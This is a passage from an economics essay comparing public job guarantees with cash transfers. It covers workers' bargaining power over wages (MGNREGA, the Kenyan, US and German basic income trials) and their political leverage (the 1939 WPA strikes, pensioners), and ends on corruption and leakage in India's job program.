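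The World Bank paper also found that farmers responded to the higher wages by hiring less labor. To make up for it, they and their families worked more on their own land, used more machinery and fertilizer, and moved into crops with higher risks and returns. Small farmers did this most. So some employers responded to a better public offer by mechanizing, as the bargaining example suggested they would, even where labor was very cheap.

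### Why landowners could pay more

The best evidence comes from a reform that improved how the program operated, including how it paid people. Officials introduced the reform across sub-districts in random order, so differences between early and late sub-districts are unlikely to have another cause. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General equilibrium effects of (improving) public employment programs*, found that the reform raised the earnings of households in the program by 14% and reduced poverty by 26%. About 86% of the increase in income came from earnings outside the program, mainly because private employers paid more and hired more, and the rest came from program wages.

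An earlier draft of the study estimated that private wages for unskilled work rose by 6.2%, and that reservation wages, the lowest wages people would accept, rose by a similar amount. Private employment also rose, which needs explaining because employers usually hire less when wages rise.

An employer with few competitors can behave differently. Suppose a landowner employs ten laborers at 50 a day. An eleventh villager will not work for less than 54, and if he pays her that, he has to pay everyone the same. Hiring her would cost him 94 a day, 54 for her and 4 more for each of the other ten. If her work would add 90 a day to the value of the crop, he will not hire her, even though she would work for much less than that.

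Suppose a public worksite now offers 60 a day to anyone who asks. The landowner has to pay his ten laborers 60 to keep them, which costs him an extra 100. But the eleventh now costs only 60, because hiring her no longer means giving the others a raise. He hires her and makes 30 on her work. He ends the day 70 worse off, while the village has higher wages and one more private job. If many farmers had been competing for labor, each would already have been paying about what the last worker was worth to him. A higher public wage would then have ended any job that produced less than 60.

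Consistent with this example, Muralidharan and colleagues found larger employment gains in villages where fewer people owned the land, which is where employers have the most room to hold wages down. Returns to land also fell. If wages had risen because the public works made farming more productive, through better roads or irrigation for instance, returns to land should have risen too. Instead, landowners seem to have paid for at least part of the wage increase.

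Bargaining power is probably only part of the explanation. Non-farm businesses also grew in number and hired more workers despite the higher wages, which Muralidharan and colleagues link to local demand. Laborers with more money spend some of it nearby, so shops and workshops need more staff. A cash transfer could have the same effect without giving anyone a public job, so the 86% figure should not be read as a measure of bargaining power alone.

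The argument about employer power depends on the rise in private employment, which is a less settled finding than the rise in wages. The earlier draft reported no change in private employment, the published version reported a rise, and Imbert and Papp found a fall. The last two results could both be right because they concern different events. Imbert and Papp's result concerns the program's introduction, when public work took up days that people had been selling to private employers. The published result concerns a later reform that added little to people's income from public work, so it may have taken few extra days from private employers while making the public job a more believable alternative.

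Every sub-district in the experiment already had the program and the same legal right to work, so the experiment compared a well-run guarantee with a badly run one. Wages rose when the guarantee became more reliable. A law by itself would presumably have raised them much less.

### Where public jobs have done less

Sukhtankar (2016) reviewed ten years of research on the Indian program before the results of that experiment were published in final form. He concluded that the program seems to have raised private wages in rural areas, but he called the word "guarantee" a misnomer because officials ration the work. Administration also varied so much across the country that researchers in different places were in effect studying different programs, which explains much of the disagreement about its effects. Where few people could get public work, landowners had little reason to fear losing laborers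 to it. National averages combine these places with the few states where the program worked well. Sukhtankar also found that older children did worse in school, a harm from the program that wage figures don't measure. They may have taken paid work themselves, or taken over work at home from parents who did.

Evidence from other countries looks less encouraging. J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials, summarizes studies from low- and middle-income countries in *Public works programs and labor market outcomes* (2024). Participants earn more while the work lasts but usually have no advantage in the labor market several years later, although many keep some savings or assets. This counts against public works as training, but it matters less for bargaining power, which depends on the offer still being open. A landowner who raised wages from 50 to 60 to compete with a public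 worksite can lower them again once the worksite closes.

Evaluations of such programs usually compare participants with non-participants, which can also hide a wage effect. Suppose public hiring raises private wages in a town by 5 a day. Participants earn the extra 5 in their private jobs, but so do neighbors who never joined. Researchers will find no difference between the two groups and may conclude that the program did nothing for wages. To detect the increase, they have to compare whole labor markets.

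The effect of public works on wages is difficult to measure by comparing neighborhoods within a city, because people live in one neighborhood and work in another. *Urban Public Works in Spatial Equilibrium* (Imbert, Mejia-Mantilla and colleagues, 2021) studied a public works program for poor residents of Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, which officials introduced neighborhood by neighborhood in random order. Participants did less private work. The researchers combined this result with commuting data in a model of the city's labor market and estimated that the full program raised private wages by 18.6%. This very large estimate depends on the model being right, because there was no identical city without the program to compare with Addis Ababa. Still, it suggests that the Indian results are not peculiar to villages where a few families own the land.

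### Cash for whole villages

GiveDirectly's trial in rural Kenya is the closest equivalent for cash, since it covered entire villages. GiveDirectly promised some villages about $22.50 a month per adult, roughly two-thirds of Kenya's extreme poverty line, for 12 years. Others received the same monthly amount for two years, or about $500 in a single payment, and a comparison group received nothing. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* lists 14,474 households in 295 villages. One of the researchers, Michael Faye, was also president of GiveDirectly, so he had a stake in the outcome, though he worked with academic economists.

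Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, found that people who received the monthly income moved from wage jobs into self-employment without working less overall. This suggests that they were using the money to stop working for somebody else. The villages had more businesses, mostly outside farming, with higher revenues and net revenues. Press coverage of the results reported that village wages also rose, because fewer people were competing for jobs. If so, wages rose for much the same reason as in India, except that workers left for self-employment instead of a public worksite.

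The other payment schedules complicate this. By the time of the survey, villages with the two-year income had received as much money as those with the 12-year promise, but the economic effects were noticeably smaller in the two-year villages. People who expected more payments seem to have been more willing to save for large purchases, such as stock for a shop. But Banerjee and colleagues found that the single payment worked at least as well as the long-term income. Someone who has spent a lump sum on a business has no check coming next month if she wants to turn down a job. So people may have left wage work more because they had the capital to start a business than because they had the security of a regular income.

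Income from a business can also stop when a monthly payment would continue. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2020) reported in *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* that recipients lost the extra income from their new businesses during the pandemic, which coincided with the lean season in farming. They had moved from working for an employer to relying on customers, who stopped coming. The transfers continued, which in this case gave the long-term income an obvious advantage over the lump sum.

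### Cash for scattered individuals

The OpenResearch trial gives more detailed evidence on how people in a rich country use the power to refuse. For *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Participants lived in two US states and were 21 to 40 years old at the start. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900, so the larger payments added about 40%. The researchers combined surveys with employers' reports to the state and time diaries on a phone app. About 96% of participants answered the final survey, an unusually high share that makes it hard to attribute the results to people dropping out.

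Recipients worked one to two hours less a week than the control group, and their partners cut back by a similar amount. The share of recipients in work was 3.9 percentage points lower. That figure combines survey answers, which alone give a difference of 2.2 points, with employers' reports, which give 6.6 but miss gig work. Excluding the transfer, recipients' own annual income was about $1,800 lower than it would otherwise have been.

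Most of the reduction came from people who were not working at all, with little sign of workers cutting their hours. This may be because many workers could not choose their hours, and so could work less only by leaving their jobs. When the trial began, 44% of those with jobs said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours than they did.

Spells out of work lasted 7.8 months on average in the control group and 0.8 months longer among recipients. Recipients were more likely to have applied for a job recently, but they sent fewer applications. This looks like selectivity, as one would expect from people who no longer had to take the first job they could get. But Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about working conditions and found no improvement. They can also rule out a wage gain of more than 60 cents an hour, which is 4% for somebody who earns $15.

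In the worked example, cash worth about half the wage raised the wage by 12%, before counting the effort of working. No comparable increase occurred here, and the simplest explanation is that nobody negotiated. An employer that advertises a job at $15 an hour does not know which applicants receive a monthly check and would have no reason to pay them more. Recipients could still have used the money to wait for a better employer. But Birnbaum and De Wispelaere's second condition was that a comparable or better job must be available, and cash does not create one.

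Some features of the trial would have weakened any effect on bargaining. ACF, the US Administration for Children and Families, lists only 58% of participants as employed at the outset, so many had no job to threaten to leave. Participants also knew when the payments would end. In the last year recipients searched harder for work and the gap in employment narrowed, which suggests they were preparing for the end of the payments. A permanent income might have made them bolder with employers, but it might equally have led more of them to stop working, since the gap had been growing until the last year.

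Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen paid €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 similar people who received no transfer. More than two million people applied, but the researchers restricted the trial to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had middling incomes. Hardly any participants were looking for work. The payments raised recipients' household incomes by 46% to 110%, a larger increase than most OpenResearch participants got.

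Employment did not change, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect larger than 5 percentage points in either direction. Recipients reported working about 1.3 fewer hours a week, almost the same reduction as in the United States, but with only 107 recipients, the reduction could be due to chance. Some appear to have moved from full-time to part-time work.

The German surveys also asked people directly what pay they would refuse. Recipients said they would quit if their pay fell by 10.6%, compared with 10.8% in the control group. To accept a new job, they wanted €73 less in monthly take-home pay than the control group did. That difference is well within the margin of error, which also makes an increase of more than about €90, or 4%, unlikely. Recipients were no more likely to change employers, which surprised the researchers. They sent about one job application every six months,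 compared with one and a half in the control group, and spent less time looking for other jobs. Although recipients could afford to risk changing jobs, they appear to have become more content to stay in the ones they had.

Bernhard and colleagues had shown beforehand that theory alone could not predict the result, using a bargaining model much like the worked example but with job searches and working conditions added. In one version, a small basic income strengthens the worker's position so much that she gains more than the cash itself, while a large one lets her employer keep part of the benefit. The trial gives little support to either possibility. It found no rise in wage demands, which supporters of basic income would hope for, and no clear sign of a fall, which Paul and colleagues' warning about subsidized bad jobs might suggest. The participants were single people with steady jobs in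 a country with strong unemployment insurance, and they may already have felt able to leave, whereas a packer with no savings and no claim to benefits has more to gain.

The OpenResearch results are more negative than is typical for a US trial. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people. In the 30 that were randomized and published employment results, the share of people in work rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. All but four of the 30 had fewer than 500 recipients. Payments across all the pilots averaged about $12,000 a person, a third of what OpenResearch paid, so most were a weaker test of whether people would refuse work.

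### Comparing like with like

Alaska's dividend reaches a whole labor market and has no end date, a combination none of the cash trials had. In a 2022 study cited by Bernhard and colleagues, the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. According to Vivalt and colleagues, the dividend was $1,606 in 2019, or about $134 a month, and few people could leave a job on that amount. Some residents may also have worked less while others found jobs because their neighbors had more to spend, leaving total employment unchanged.

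| Program | Who had the better fallback | Size and length | Result for private pay and work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGNREGA, phased rollout | Rural households in whole districts | Up to 100 days of work a year, no end date | Wages rose, private work fell |
| MGNREGA, improved administration | Rural households in whole sub-districts | The same promise, more reliably kept | Wages and private employment rose |
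| Addis Ababa public works | Poor residents, by neighborhood | Limited public jobs | Wages up 18.6% in a model of the full program |
| Kenyan trial | Everyone in selected villages | About $22.50 a month for up to 12 years | Shift from wage jobs to self-employment |
| Alaska dividend | All residents | $1,606 in 2019, no end date | No change in employment, more part-time work |
| OpenResearch trial | 1,000 scattered people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | Fewer people in work, no better jobs or pay |
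| German trial | 107 scattered single people | €1,200 a month for three years | No change in employment, job moves or wage demands |

Public job programs have a better record on wages than cash transfers, partly because they have been tested at a larger scale. All three job programs in the table reached a large part of a labor market, while the two cash trials that paid enough to live on, or nearly enough, reached very few of the people in theirs. Comparing India with the United States would also mix the effect of the policy with the effects of the country, the program's scale and how long the support was promised to last.

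India and Kenya offer the fairest comparison because both programs reached whole rural communities with very low wages. Both gave people another way to earn a living, through public worksites in India and their own businesses in Kenya. The Indian evidence is stronger because a randomized study and several others found that wages moved in the same direction. But nothing in the Kenyan trial suggests that cash fails to reduce employers' power over workers when a whole village receives it.

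In the rich-country trials, three years of generous cash did not lead individuals to demand or find better jobs. None of the job programs in the table ran in a rich country, so there is no comparable result for a guaranteed job. The Indian mechanism could also work in rich countries, because it requires only that employers face little competition for workers and that workers believe the public job offer. These studies cannot show whether an American warehouse has as much room to raise pay as an Indian landowner.

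### When employers need fewer people

These results all come from economies that still needed workers. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes how that could change. While AI is a tool that people use, human work keeps a stable share of national income. Under full automation, that share falls steeply, and wages gradually stop being people's main source of income.

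Under partial automation, the Indian findings should apply best to tasks that still require a person. An employer with few competitors can raise pay without cutting jobs as long as workers produce more than they cost. A machine that does the same work reduces how far pay can rise before jobs are lost. If the landowner in the example could rent one for 55 a day per laborer replaced, he would do that rather than match a public offer of 60, and he would employ no laborers. Indian farmers had already begun to buy machinery when wages rose, and cheaper machines would make that response more common.

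The workers who keep bargaining power may not be the ones who are best paid today. Growiec and colleagues suggest that a shortage of robots could favor manual workers for a time, at the expense of knowledge workers. If so, evidence about farm laborers would be more useful than it first appears, and evidence about office staff would be less useful.

The studies of private wages would barely apply under full automation. The Indian reform was so effective because private employers supplied about 12 of every 14 rupees of extra income. If private employers stopped hiring, the whole gain would have to come from the public budget. The cash trials have a similar limit. OpenResearch's recipients could leave a job because they expected to find another, and they started looking again as the payments ran out, which would be pointless if nobody were hiring.

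## Votes, protests and strikes as power over governments

If private employers stop hiring, people who live on a public wage or a public payment can bargain only with the government that provides it. Their political leverage is their ability to make that government act. Most studies instead measure whether recipients vote for the politicians in office, which is easier to measure, but a large effect on votes can mean that recipients have a lot of leverage or almost none.

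In a hypothetical town of 100 voters, the mayor wins by 52 to 48, and 30 of her votes come from people in a public program. If all 30 would vote for her whatever she did, she could cut their pay and still win, and her opponent would gain none of their votes by promising to restore it. But if three of them would switch to her opponent over a cut, she would lose by 51 to 49, so she has to consider the interests of all 30.

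Recipients who vote for the incumbent out of gratitude for a job or a payment mainly help the incumbent. Their gratitude gives them leverage only if they are ready to withdraw their support. Independence and organization give recipients leverage. Recipients are independent if nobody can take away their income for opposing the government, and organization lets thousands of them confront a minister together.

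### Public jobs and elections

Franklin Roosevelt's opponents accused him of buying elections with relief jobs. Kantor, Fishback and Wallis (2013), in *Did the New Deal Solidify the 1932 Democratic Realignment?*, compared US counties and found that those with more relief and public works spending gave Democratic presidential candidates modestly more support in the long run. The comparison had to allow for the possibility that officials had sent money where it would win votes.

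Other research suggests that voters moved only partly out of gratitude. Caughey and colleagues (2020) found that Republicans who switched to the Democrats were much more supportive of New Deal policies than Republicans who stayed. People who join a party because they want a policy can leave if the party drops it. *The New Deal Realignment in Real Time* presents evidence from nearly 200 opinion surveys that the Democrats won lasting support only in the late 1940s, more because of the Second World War and postwar prosperity than because of the New Deal.

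Indian voters seem to have judged MGNREGA by how well it worked. *May There Be Victory* (Zimmermann 2015) compared districts that narrowly qualified for early access with districts that narrowly missed it. Where officials ran the program badly, support for the government fell the longer the program had been in place. Where they ran it well, the decline was smaller, more people voted, and incumbents of every party gained. Places with competent officials may differ in other ways that affect elections, but the results look more like voters using leverage than showing gratitude, because they gave less support to politicians who failed to deliver the promised work.

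Voters can safely punish a government for a bad job guarantee only if local politicians cannot withhold work from them in return. *Post-clientelistic initiatives in a patronage democracy* (Das and Maiorano, 2019) studied Andhra Pradesh between 2009 and 2017 and found that the ruling party did not use the job guarantee to buy votes. A laborer there could presumably support another party without losing her place at a worksite. Where a local boss controls the list of workers, the same job could make her less independent than before.

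### Public work and insurgency

Governments also worry about violence. When MGNREGA began, Maoist insurgents were active in many of the poor districts that received it first, and people without work may be easier to recruit. Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, found that poor monsoons were followed by more violence before the program, and that this link largely disappeared once people could get public work. Khanna and Zimmermann (2017), in *Guns and Butter?*, found that violence rose at first, largely because police attacked insurgents more often. They suggest that villagers who expected benefits from the government became more willing to give the police information.

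These findings are compatible, since one covers the months after the program arrived and the other covers how districts coped with bad harvests over several years. In both, the state gained control as villagers gained an income. Fear of unrest may therefore persuade a government to start a program, but if the program works, unrest subsides and the government has less to fear. A cash payment could have a similar effect, because the effect in Fetzer's study came from having some income when crops failed.

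### The WPA strikes

The fullest test of whether people in public jobs can gain anything by striking comes from the United States in the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration (WPA) paid unemployed people a monthly "security wage", which was more than they had received on relief but less than private firms paid. *Contesting the Status of Relief Workers during the New Deal* (2005) argues that treating these workers partly as public employees and partly as people on relief encouraged them to fight over their rights. Employees who are unhappy with their pay can strike, but many people expected relief recipients to be thankful for whatever they got.

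The workers' main organization was the Workers Alliance of America, which socialists founded in 1935 and communists joined the next year. By 1938 it claimed 800,000 members in 1,400 local chapters, according to SNAC, an online directory of archives. In 1936 one of its leaders had privately estimated 15,000 to 20,000 dues-paying members. The Alliance grew as the WPA did, partly because people with a wage could afford the dues. By 1939 WPA employees were about three quarters of the paying members, so each round of layoffs weakened the organization resisting it.

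Skilled workers had already won a concession on hourly pay. In 1935 some 2,000 union bricklayers, carpenters and other craftsmen in New York walked out over the new security wage, as Time reported in *Work or Starve?* The wage raised their monthly pay by about half but required at least 120 hours of work a month, which put their hourly pay well below union rates. Under a compromise the next year, craftsmen worked only as many hours as it took to earn the monthly wage at the union rate, which was about 50 hours for some trades.

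Congress ended this arrangement in a relief act that took effect on July 1, 1939. Everyone now had to work 130 hours a month for the security wage. For a plumber who had earned it in 50 hours, hourly pay would fall by more than 60%. The act also required the WPA to lay off all non-veterans who had worked there for 18 months without a break, and to make them wait 30 days before they could rejoin the waiting list. Funding fell so far that the WPA would have to employ over a million fewer people.

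The best account of what followed is a 1971 article in the journal Minnesota History by Herman Erickson, a professor of labor relations. He was teaching economics for the WPA in Minneapolis at the time, and a grand jury indicted him over the strike, but prosecutors later dropped the charge. He clearly sides with the strikers, but he relies largely on court files and newspapers.

WPA workers returned from a holiday weekend on July 5 to find notices of the new hours, and many walked out without waiting for a union to call a strike. Erickson estimates that perhaps 18,000 were on strike in Minnesota by the end of the next day. Nationwide, about 123,000 missed at least one full day, according to the Labor Department's official review, *Strikes in 1939* (Crowther 1940).

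Building unions led many of the walkouts because they feared that union rates on private projects would fall if the government hired large numbers of craftsmen for the WPA at less than the going hourly rate. They feared the reverse of what happened in India, where a public job that paid more than landowners did pushed private wages up.

The strikers had powerful allies. Time reported that the country's two rival union federations, the conservative AFL and the more liberal CIO, joined the Workers Alliance in attacking the 130-hour rule. But the rule had come from the administration itself, at the request of Colonel Francis Harrington, the head of the WPA.

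In earlier disputes the WPA had closed its projects until the two sides settled, but this time it kept them open under police protection. Washington ordered that anyone who stayed away for five days be dismissed and said that strikers who lost their jobs would get no relief. By July 12 the WPA had sent thousands of dismissal notices, even though some members of Congress were trying to restore union rates, according to *Relief Strikers Dismissed*, a wire report in the Papers Past newspaper archive. Two days later Roosevelt told reporters, "You cannot strike against the government," although no law at the time prohibited federal employees from striking.

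That evening in Minneapolis, police fired guns and tear gas into a crowd outside a WPA sewing project. They killed Emil Bergstrom, an elderly man on relief, and 17 other people were hurt. The mayor then refused to keep policing federal projects, and the WPA stopped most of its work in the city for several days.

Projects reopened on July 21 under an agreement that kept the 130-hour requirement. The WPA took back dismissed strikers who wanted to return if they swore they had not broken the relief law. Minnesota's governor said the strikers had retreated on every demand, while the mayor called the deal a "disgraceful surrender" by the WPA. The strikers seem to have recovered their jobs because of disorder that the city would no longer police, since the unfinished construction had not changed Washington's position.

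The following Monday a federal grand jury began investigating. About 25 FBI agents had stood among the pickets in work clothes, and some of them testified. The jury indicted 162 people, 55 of them women, mostly for using threats or force to keep others from working. This was a felony under a clause Congress had written to stop politicians from manipulating WPA workers. Bail for the first 43 people averaged about $5,000, nearly seven years' pay for someone earning $60 a month.

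After three trials, 15 people went to prison for between 30 days and eight months, and 17 received suspended sentences. The Justice Department then dropped 120 of the remaining 125 cases. It said in its motion that Roosevelt felt the defendants had "learned their lesson" that they had no right to strike. But the judge had told juries that the defendants did have that right and were charged only with conspiracy and intimidation. Federal prosecutors brought no such cases in any other city, although the unrest had reached 37 states.

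By late July the strike had "petered out", in the words of Time's *System Wrecked?*, and Congress showed no sign of changing the 130-hour rule.

### Why the coal miners won

A soft-coal stoppage in the same year turned out very differently. According to Crowther, the miners stopped work at the beginning of April, and about 330,000 of them were idle by early May. Mine owners had little coal to sell, and Roosevelt invited both sides to the White House. Fifteen of the 21 employers' associations accepted the union's terms on May 12, and most of the others followed within a week. A strike by 15,000 workers who made car bodies at the Briggs company in Detroit left at least 50,000 people in other plants with nothing to do.

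Roosevelt's government did not need the WPA's output in this way. No company lost sales when work stopped on a public building project, and the government saved the wages of every striker who left the payroll. According to Erickson, average WPA employment fell from 3.45 million in the second half of 1938 to 2.02 million in the second half of 1939. That drop of 1.43 million was more than eleven times the number of strikers, so they were threatening to withhold labor the government was already trying to do without.

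Strike committees also asked staff at nursery schools and hospital-related projects to stay on the job, and they did. Theirs was the work that people would have missed most. A job guarantee of the kind Tcherneva wants, with many people working in care and transport, would give its workers more power when they strike than a program of road grading would. The decision to strike would also be harder, because children and patients would suffer before the officials who set the wage.

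The change in political climate between 1935 and 1939 also mattered. In *The unemployed workers' movement*, a chapter of their 1977 book on protest by the poor, the sociologists Piven and Cloward describe how the government absorbed a militant movement of unemployed people through the movement's own leaders. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique of that book, argues that a government's response to disruption depends on the balance of interests for and against the protesters. It says public support for relief had crumbled as confidence in the economy returned. Craftsmen walked off WPA jobs in both 1935 and 1939 over much the same grievance, but in 1939 they faced a Congress that wanted a smaller program.

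The historian David Montgomery writes in *Labor and the Political Leadership of New Deal America* that work relief was a response to workers' distress and protests, but that workers had little influence over how officials designed or ran it. Unemployed people had helped push the government into creating the WPA, but once they worked for it, they could not stop Congress from changing the terms.

The WPA was one program with a shrinking budget, so the 1939 strike does not show that all strikes in public jobs will fail. Teachers and garbage collectors sometimes win because the public notices their absence within days. A standing guarantee would also give strikers more legal protection than the WPA did, because officials could not give a striker's place to the next person on a waiting list and leave her with nothing. But a legal right to a job would not fix the strikers' greatest weakness in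 1939, which was that nobody needed their work.

### India's rural workers in 2026

MGNREGA gave workers a legal claim to employment, which the WPA never did, but parliament still repealed the law. Its replacement, VB-G RAM G, promises 125 days of work a year on paper, up from 100. Two weeks before the new law took effect, the NREGA Sangharsh Morcha coalition, farmworkers' unions and labor rights groups demanded its repeal and announced protests (The New Indian Express, *Activists demand repeal of VB-G RAM G*, 2026).

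The groups calculated that the interim funding would cover about 42 days of work for each active job card in Andhra Pradesh and 14 in Maharashtra. Nikhil Dey, one of the activists, argued that state governments would try not to provide work because they would have to pay for it. These are the campaigners' own calculations, but they bear on what mattered most in the wage studies, which is whether a laborer believes she can get the public job.

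The main opposition party, Congress, said that the law would weaken "the bargaining power of rural labour". *VB G RAM G will only guarantee centralisation, burden states financially* (2026), in the same newspaper, quotes the charge and mentions a provision that supports it, a blackout period that pauses public work during the peak farming season. Landowners need laborers most in that season, so that is when a public job would do most to raise the wages they have to offer. According to Congress, four state governments objected to the pause.

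The organizers planned demonstrations in every village, protests in Delhi and *jail bharo* ("fill the jails") campaigns, in which protesters invite arrest. They did not announce a strike, presumably because a state that has to pay more of the cost of each day's work saves more money when workers stay away. Filling the jails costs the authorities money and embarrasses them.

The organizers worked with the Samyukt Kisan Morcha on the *jail bharo* campaigns. This coalition of farmers' unions had led a year of protests before the government withdrew three farm laws in 2021. The alliance was useful but slightly awkward, because some of the coalition's supporters hire the laborers whose wages MGNREGA had raised.

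The new law took effect on July 1 as planned. State governments may have raised the objections that most worried the central government. The opposition Congress party said that Madhya Pradesh, Bihar and Uttarakhand, all run by the prime minister's party, had opposed the extra cost. Congress has a strong motive to publicize such a split, but if its account is accurate, these states had bargaining power that the workers lacked, because the central government needs them to run the scheme.

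### Cash and the freedom to oppose

Cash transfers can also win votes. In 2005 a new left-wing government in Uruguay began monthly payments to poor households, using a poverty score to decide who qualified. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) compared households just above and below the cutoff. Recipients were clearly more likely to prefer the government to its predecessor, even after the payments had ended, which makes a simple exchange of money for votes less likely. Manacorda and colleagues think people had learned which politicians were willing to help them.

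In Uganda, the government invited groups of young people to apply for grants to start skilled trades, and chose randomly among the eligible groups. Blattman, Emeriau and Fiala (2018), in *Do Anti-Poverty Programs Sway Voters?*, found that recipients had higher earnings years later but did not reward the ruling party. They became more likely to join the opposition, campaign for it and vote for it. Blattman and colleagues suggest that people with their own livelihoods no longer depended on political favors and could openly support the party they preferred.

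The Ugandan experiment is the best evidence that money can give people political independence, though this explanation of its results is a hypothesis that it did not test directly. The experiment also used one-time grants. By election day, recipients had tools and customers that the government could not easily take away, whereas it could stop a monthly payment or dismiss someone from a public job. A job guarantee or universal cash transfer would therefore need strong legal protection before recipients felt as free as the Ugandan tradespeople apparently did.

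Clear rules may make recipients less grateful to politicians, because the benefit no longer seems like a favor. In *Do Nonpartisan Programmatic Policies Have Partisan Electoral Effects?*, Imai, King and Velasco Rivera (2020) studied Progresa, which paid poor Mexican families who met certain conditions, and a Mexican health insurance program. Earlier studies of Progresa had reached conflicting conclusions. Using corrected data and better methods, Imai and colleagues found that neither program changed support for incumbents.

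A universal payment would leave politicians even less discretion than these programs did, so it might earn them little gratitude. The limited discretion would help recipients, because nobody could plausibly tell them that their money depended on their vote. A job guarantee requires more local judgment, since someone must decide which project a person joins and whether she is doing the work.

In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, Broockman and colleagues (2024) found that the OpenResearch trial's cash payments had little effect on recipients' political views or participation. The money came from a nonprofit, so recipients had no government to thank or fear. They also had no common program to defend at the next election, and few would have known another recipient.

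### Pensioners without a workplace

Supporters of public jobs often argue that workplaces bring together people who can organize, while cash recipients stay scattered at home. The WPA is good evidence for the claim about workplaces. Its workers could walk out within hours of reading the same notice, and the Workers Alliance grew because of them. MGNREGA gave workers less chance to organize, because it offered a few months' work a year at most and its sites closed when a pond or road was finished.

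People without a shared workplace can still organize politically. In the 1930s, older Americans formed thousands of clubs to support the Townsend Plan, a proposal to pay $200 a month to everyone over 60 who retired and spent the money. Most had no shared workplace and were not yet receiving a federal payment. In Argentina, unemployed workers organized by blocking roads.

In *How Policies Make Citizens*, the political scientist Andrea Campbell (2003) argues that Social Security made older people unusually active in politics by giving them money, free time and a benefit to defend. Its effect was greatest among those with low incomes, who depended on the program most. In May 1981 the Reagan administration proposed a sharp cut in benefits for people who retired early, and about a week later the Senate voted unanimously against it.

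Pensioners had several advantages besides their checks. Their checks came from a single program, so one proposal could threaten millions of people at once. They believed they had earned the money through their taxes, and other voters expected to claim it too when they grew old. Organizations such as AARP, the main association of older Americans, kept them informed between elections.

A universal cash transfer would share some of these advantages. Every recipient would notice a cut, and all of them could oppose the same bill, much as Alaskans have defended their dividend. People in guaranteed jobs might find it harder to unite nationally, because a cut could lower wages in one town and close a project in another. But a basic income would not come with the belief that recipients had earned it, and they would have no distinct identity to organize around because everyone would receive the payment.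 Targeted cash would also have the problem that most voters never receive it.

The pensioners succeeded because they had votes and lawmakers believed they would use them. Most had no work to stop, so their success did not depend on withdrawal power. The workplace argument is correct that a job can help people meet and act together, but its assumption that only a job can do this is therefore wrong.

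### When most voters depend on the program

No study has measured voters' political leverage when most of them live mainly on a public job or a public payment. WPA workers, MGNREGA households and American pensioners all lived in countries where most income came from the work of people outside those groups. Alaska pays a dividend to everyone, but few residents could live on it.

If recipients were a majority of voters, they would have more votes than any group in these studies. No party could win a fair election without some of their votes, and a politician who proposed a cut could no longer rely on taxpayers to outnumber recipients. If elections stay fair and governments obey the results, both policies might be safer than the WPA's history suggests.

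In *AI & Jobs*, the policy writer Anton Leicht is more pessimistic about cash. He argues that people who are no longer useful to the labor market lose leverage over leaders and companies, and that a government could later stop paying their basic income. Money would preserve a little of their influence, because companies still want customers. His warning also applies to a job guarantee if the government doesn't need the work. In both cases, the danger depends on whether a government that no longer needs most people's labor would still have to respect their votes.

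Recipients might also lose their most useful allies. When federal marshals arrested the Minneapolis strikers in 1939, the strikers could not raise bail on $60 a month. The city's Labor Temple Association pledged its property for their bail, and local unions contributed nearly all of the more than $25,000 spent on their defense, according to Erickson. Much of that money came from the dues of workers whose private employers still needed them.

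## Corruption and political patronage

Congress changed the WPA's hours and India's parliament repealed MGNREGA openly, so workers knew whom to protest against. Local officials can weaken a program without changing any law, by stealing part of the wages or reserving jobs for their party's voters. Both abuses reduce workers' bargaining power. Theft lowers what workers actually receive from the public job, so a private employer can attract them with a lower wage. And a worker who needs a foreman's favor to get a public job cannot easily oppose the foreman's party.

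A public jobs program gives officials many chances for corruption and patronage. They decide whom to enroll and which projects to run, and they record who came, how much work each person did and what the materials cost. A universal cash transfer requires only proof that a person exists and has not already collected her money, and a reliable way to pay her.

Leakage is the share of program money that does not reach the intended recipients. A job program legitimately spends some of its budget on materials such as pipes and cement, so only the stolen part of that spending counts as leakage.

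Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government spends 100 on each policy. The job program budgets 60 for wages and 40 for materials. (India's new law caps materials at 40% of spending in each district, according to the Press Information Bureau's official guide, *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025* (2026).) The foreman reports 60 worth of work when villagers did only 45 worth, and keeps the other 15. He also pays the villagers only 42 of the 45 they earned. A supplier charges 40 for materials worth 32 and shares the extra 8 with an engineer. In the cash program, clerks collect 3 in the names of invented people, and payment agents take 2 in unofficial fees.

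| | Public job | Universal cash |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | 100 | 100 |
| Claimed for invented work or people | 15 | 3 |
| Taken from real people's pay | 3 | 2 |
| Added to bills for materials | 8 | 0 |
| Total leakage | 26 | 5 |
| Reaches its purpose | 42 in wages, 32 in materials | 95 in cash |

The job guarantee also gives the villagers a road, which the cash does not buy, so leakage is only one part of the comparison. Villagers have the least reason to report the largest theft in the example, because a foreman who invents 15 worth of work takes that money from the government, and the villagers still get their 42.

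### Who received a wage increase in Orissa

In parts of India, far more than a quarter of the money leaked. For *The Marginal Rate of Corruption in Public Programs*, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2013) tried to find the 1,938 households named in official records of MGNREGA work from three districts of Orissa, an eastern state now called Odisha. Violence kept them out of some villages. Of the 1,408 households they interviewed or confirmed as dead, departed or nonexistent, only 821 reported ever having worked for the program. Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimated that about 75% of the money leaked.

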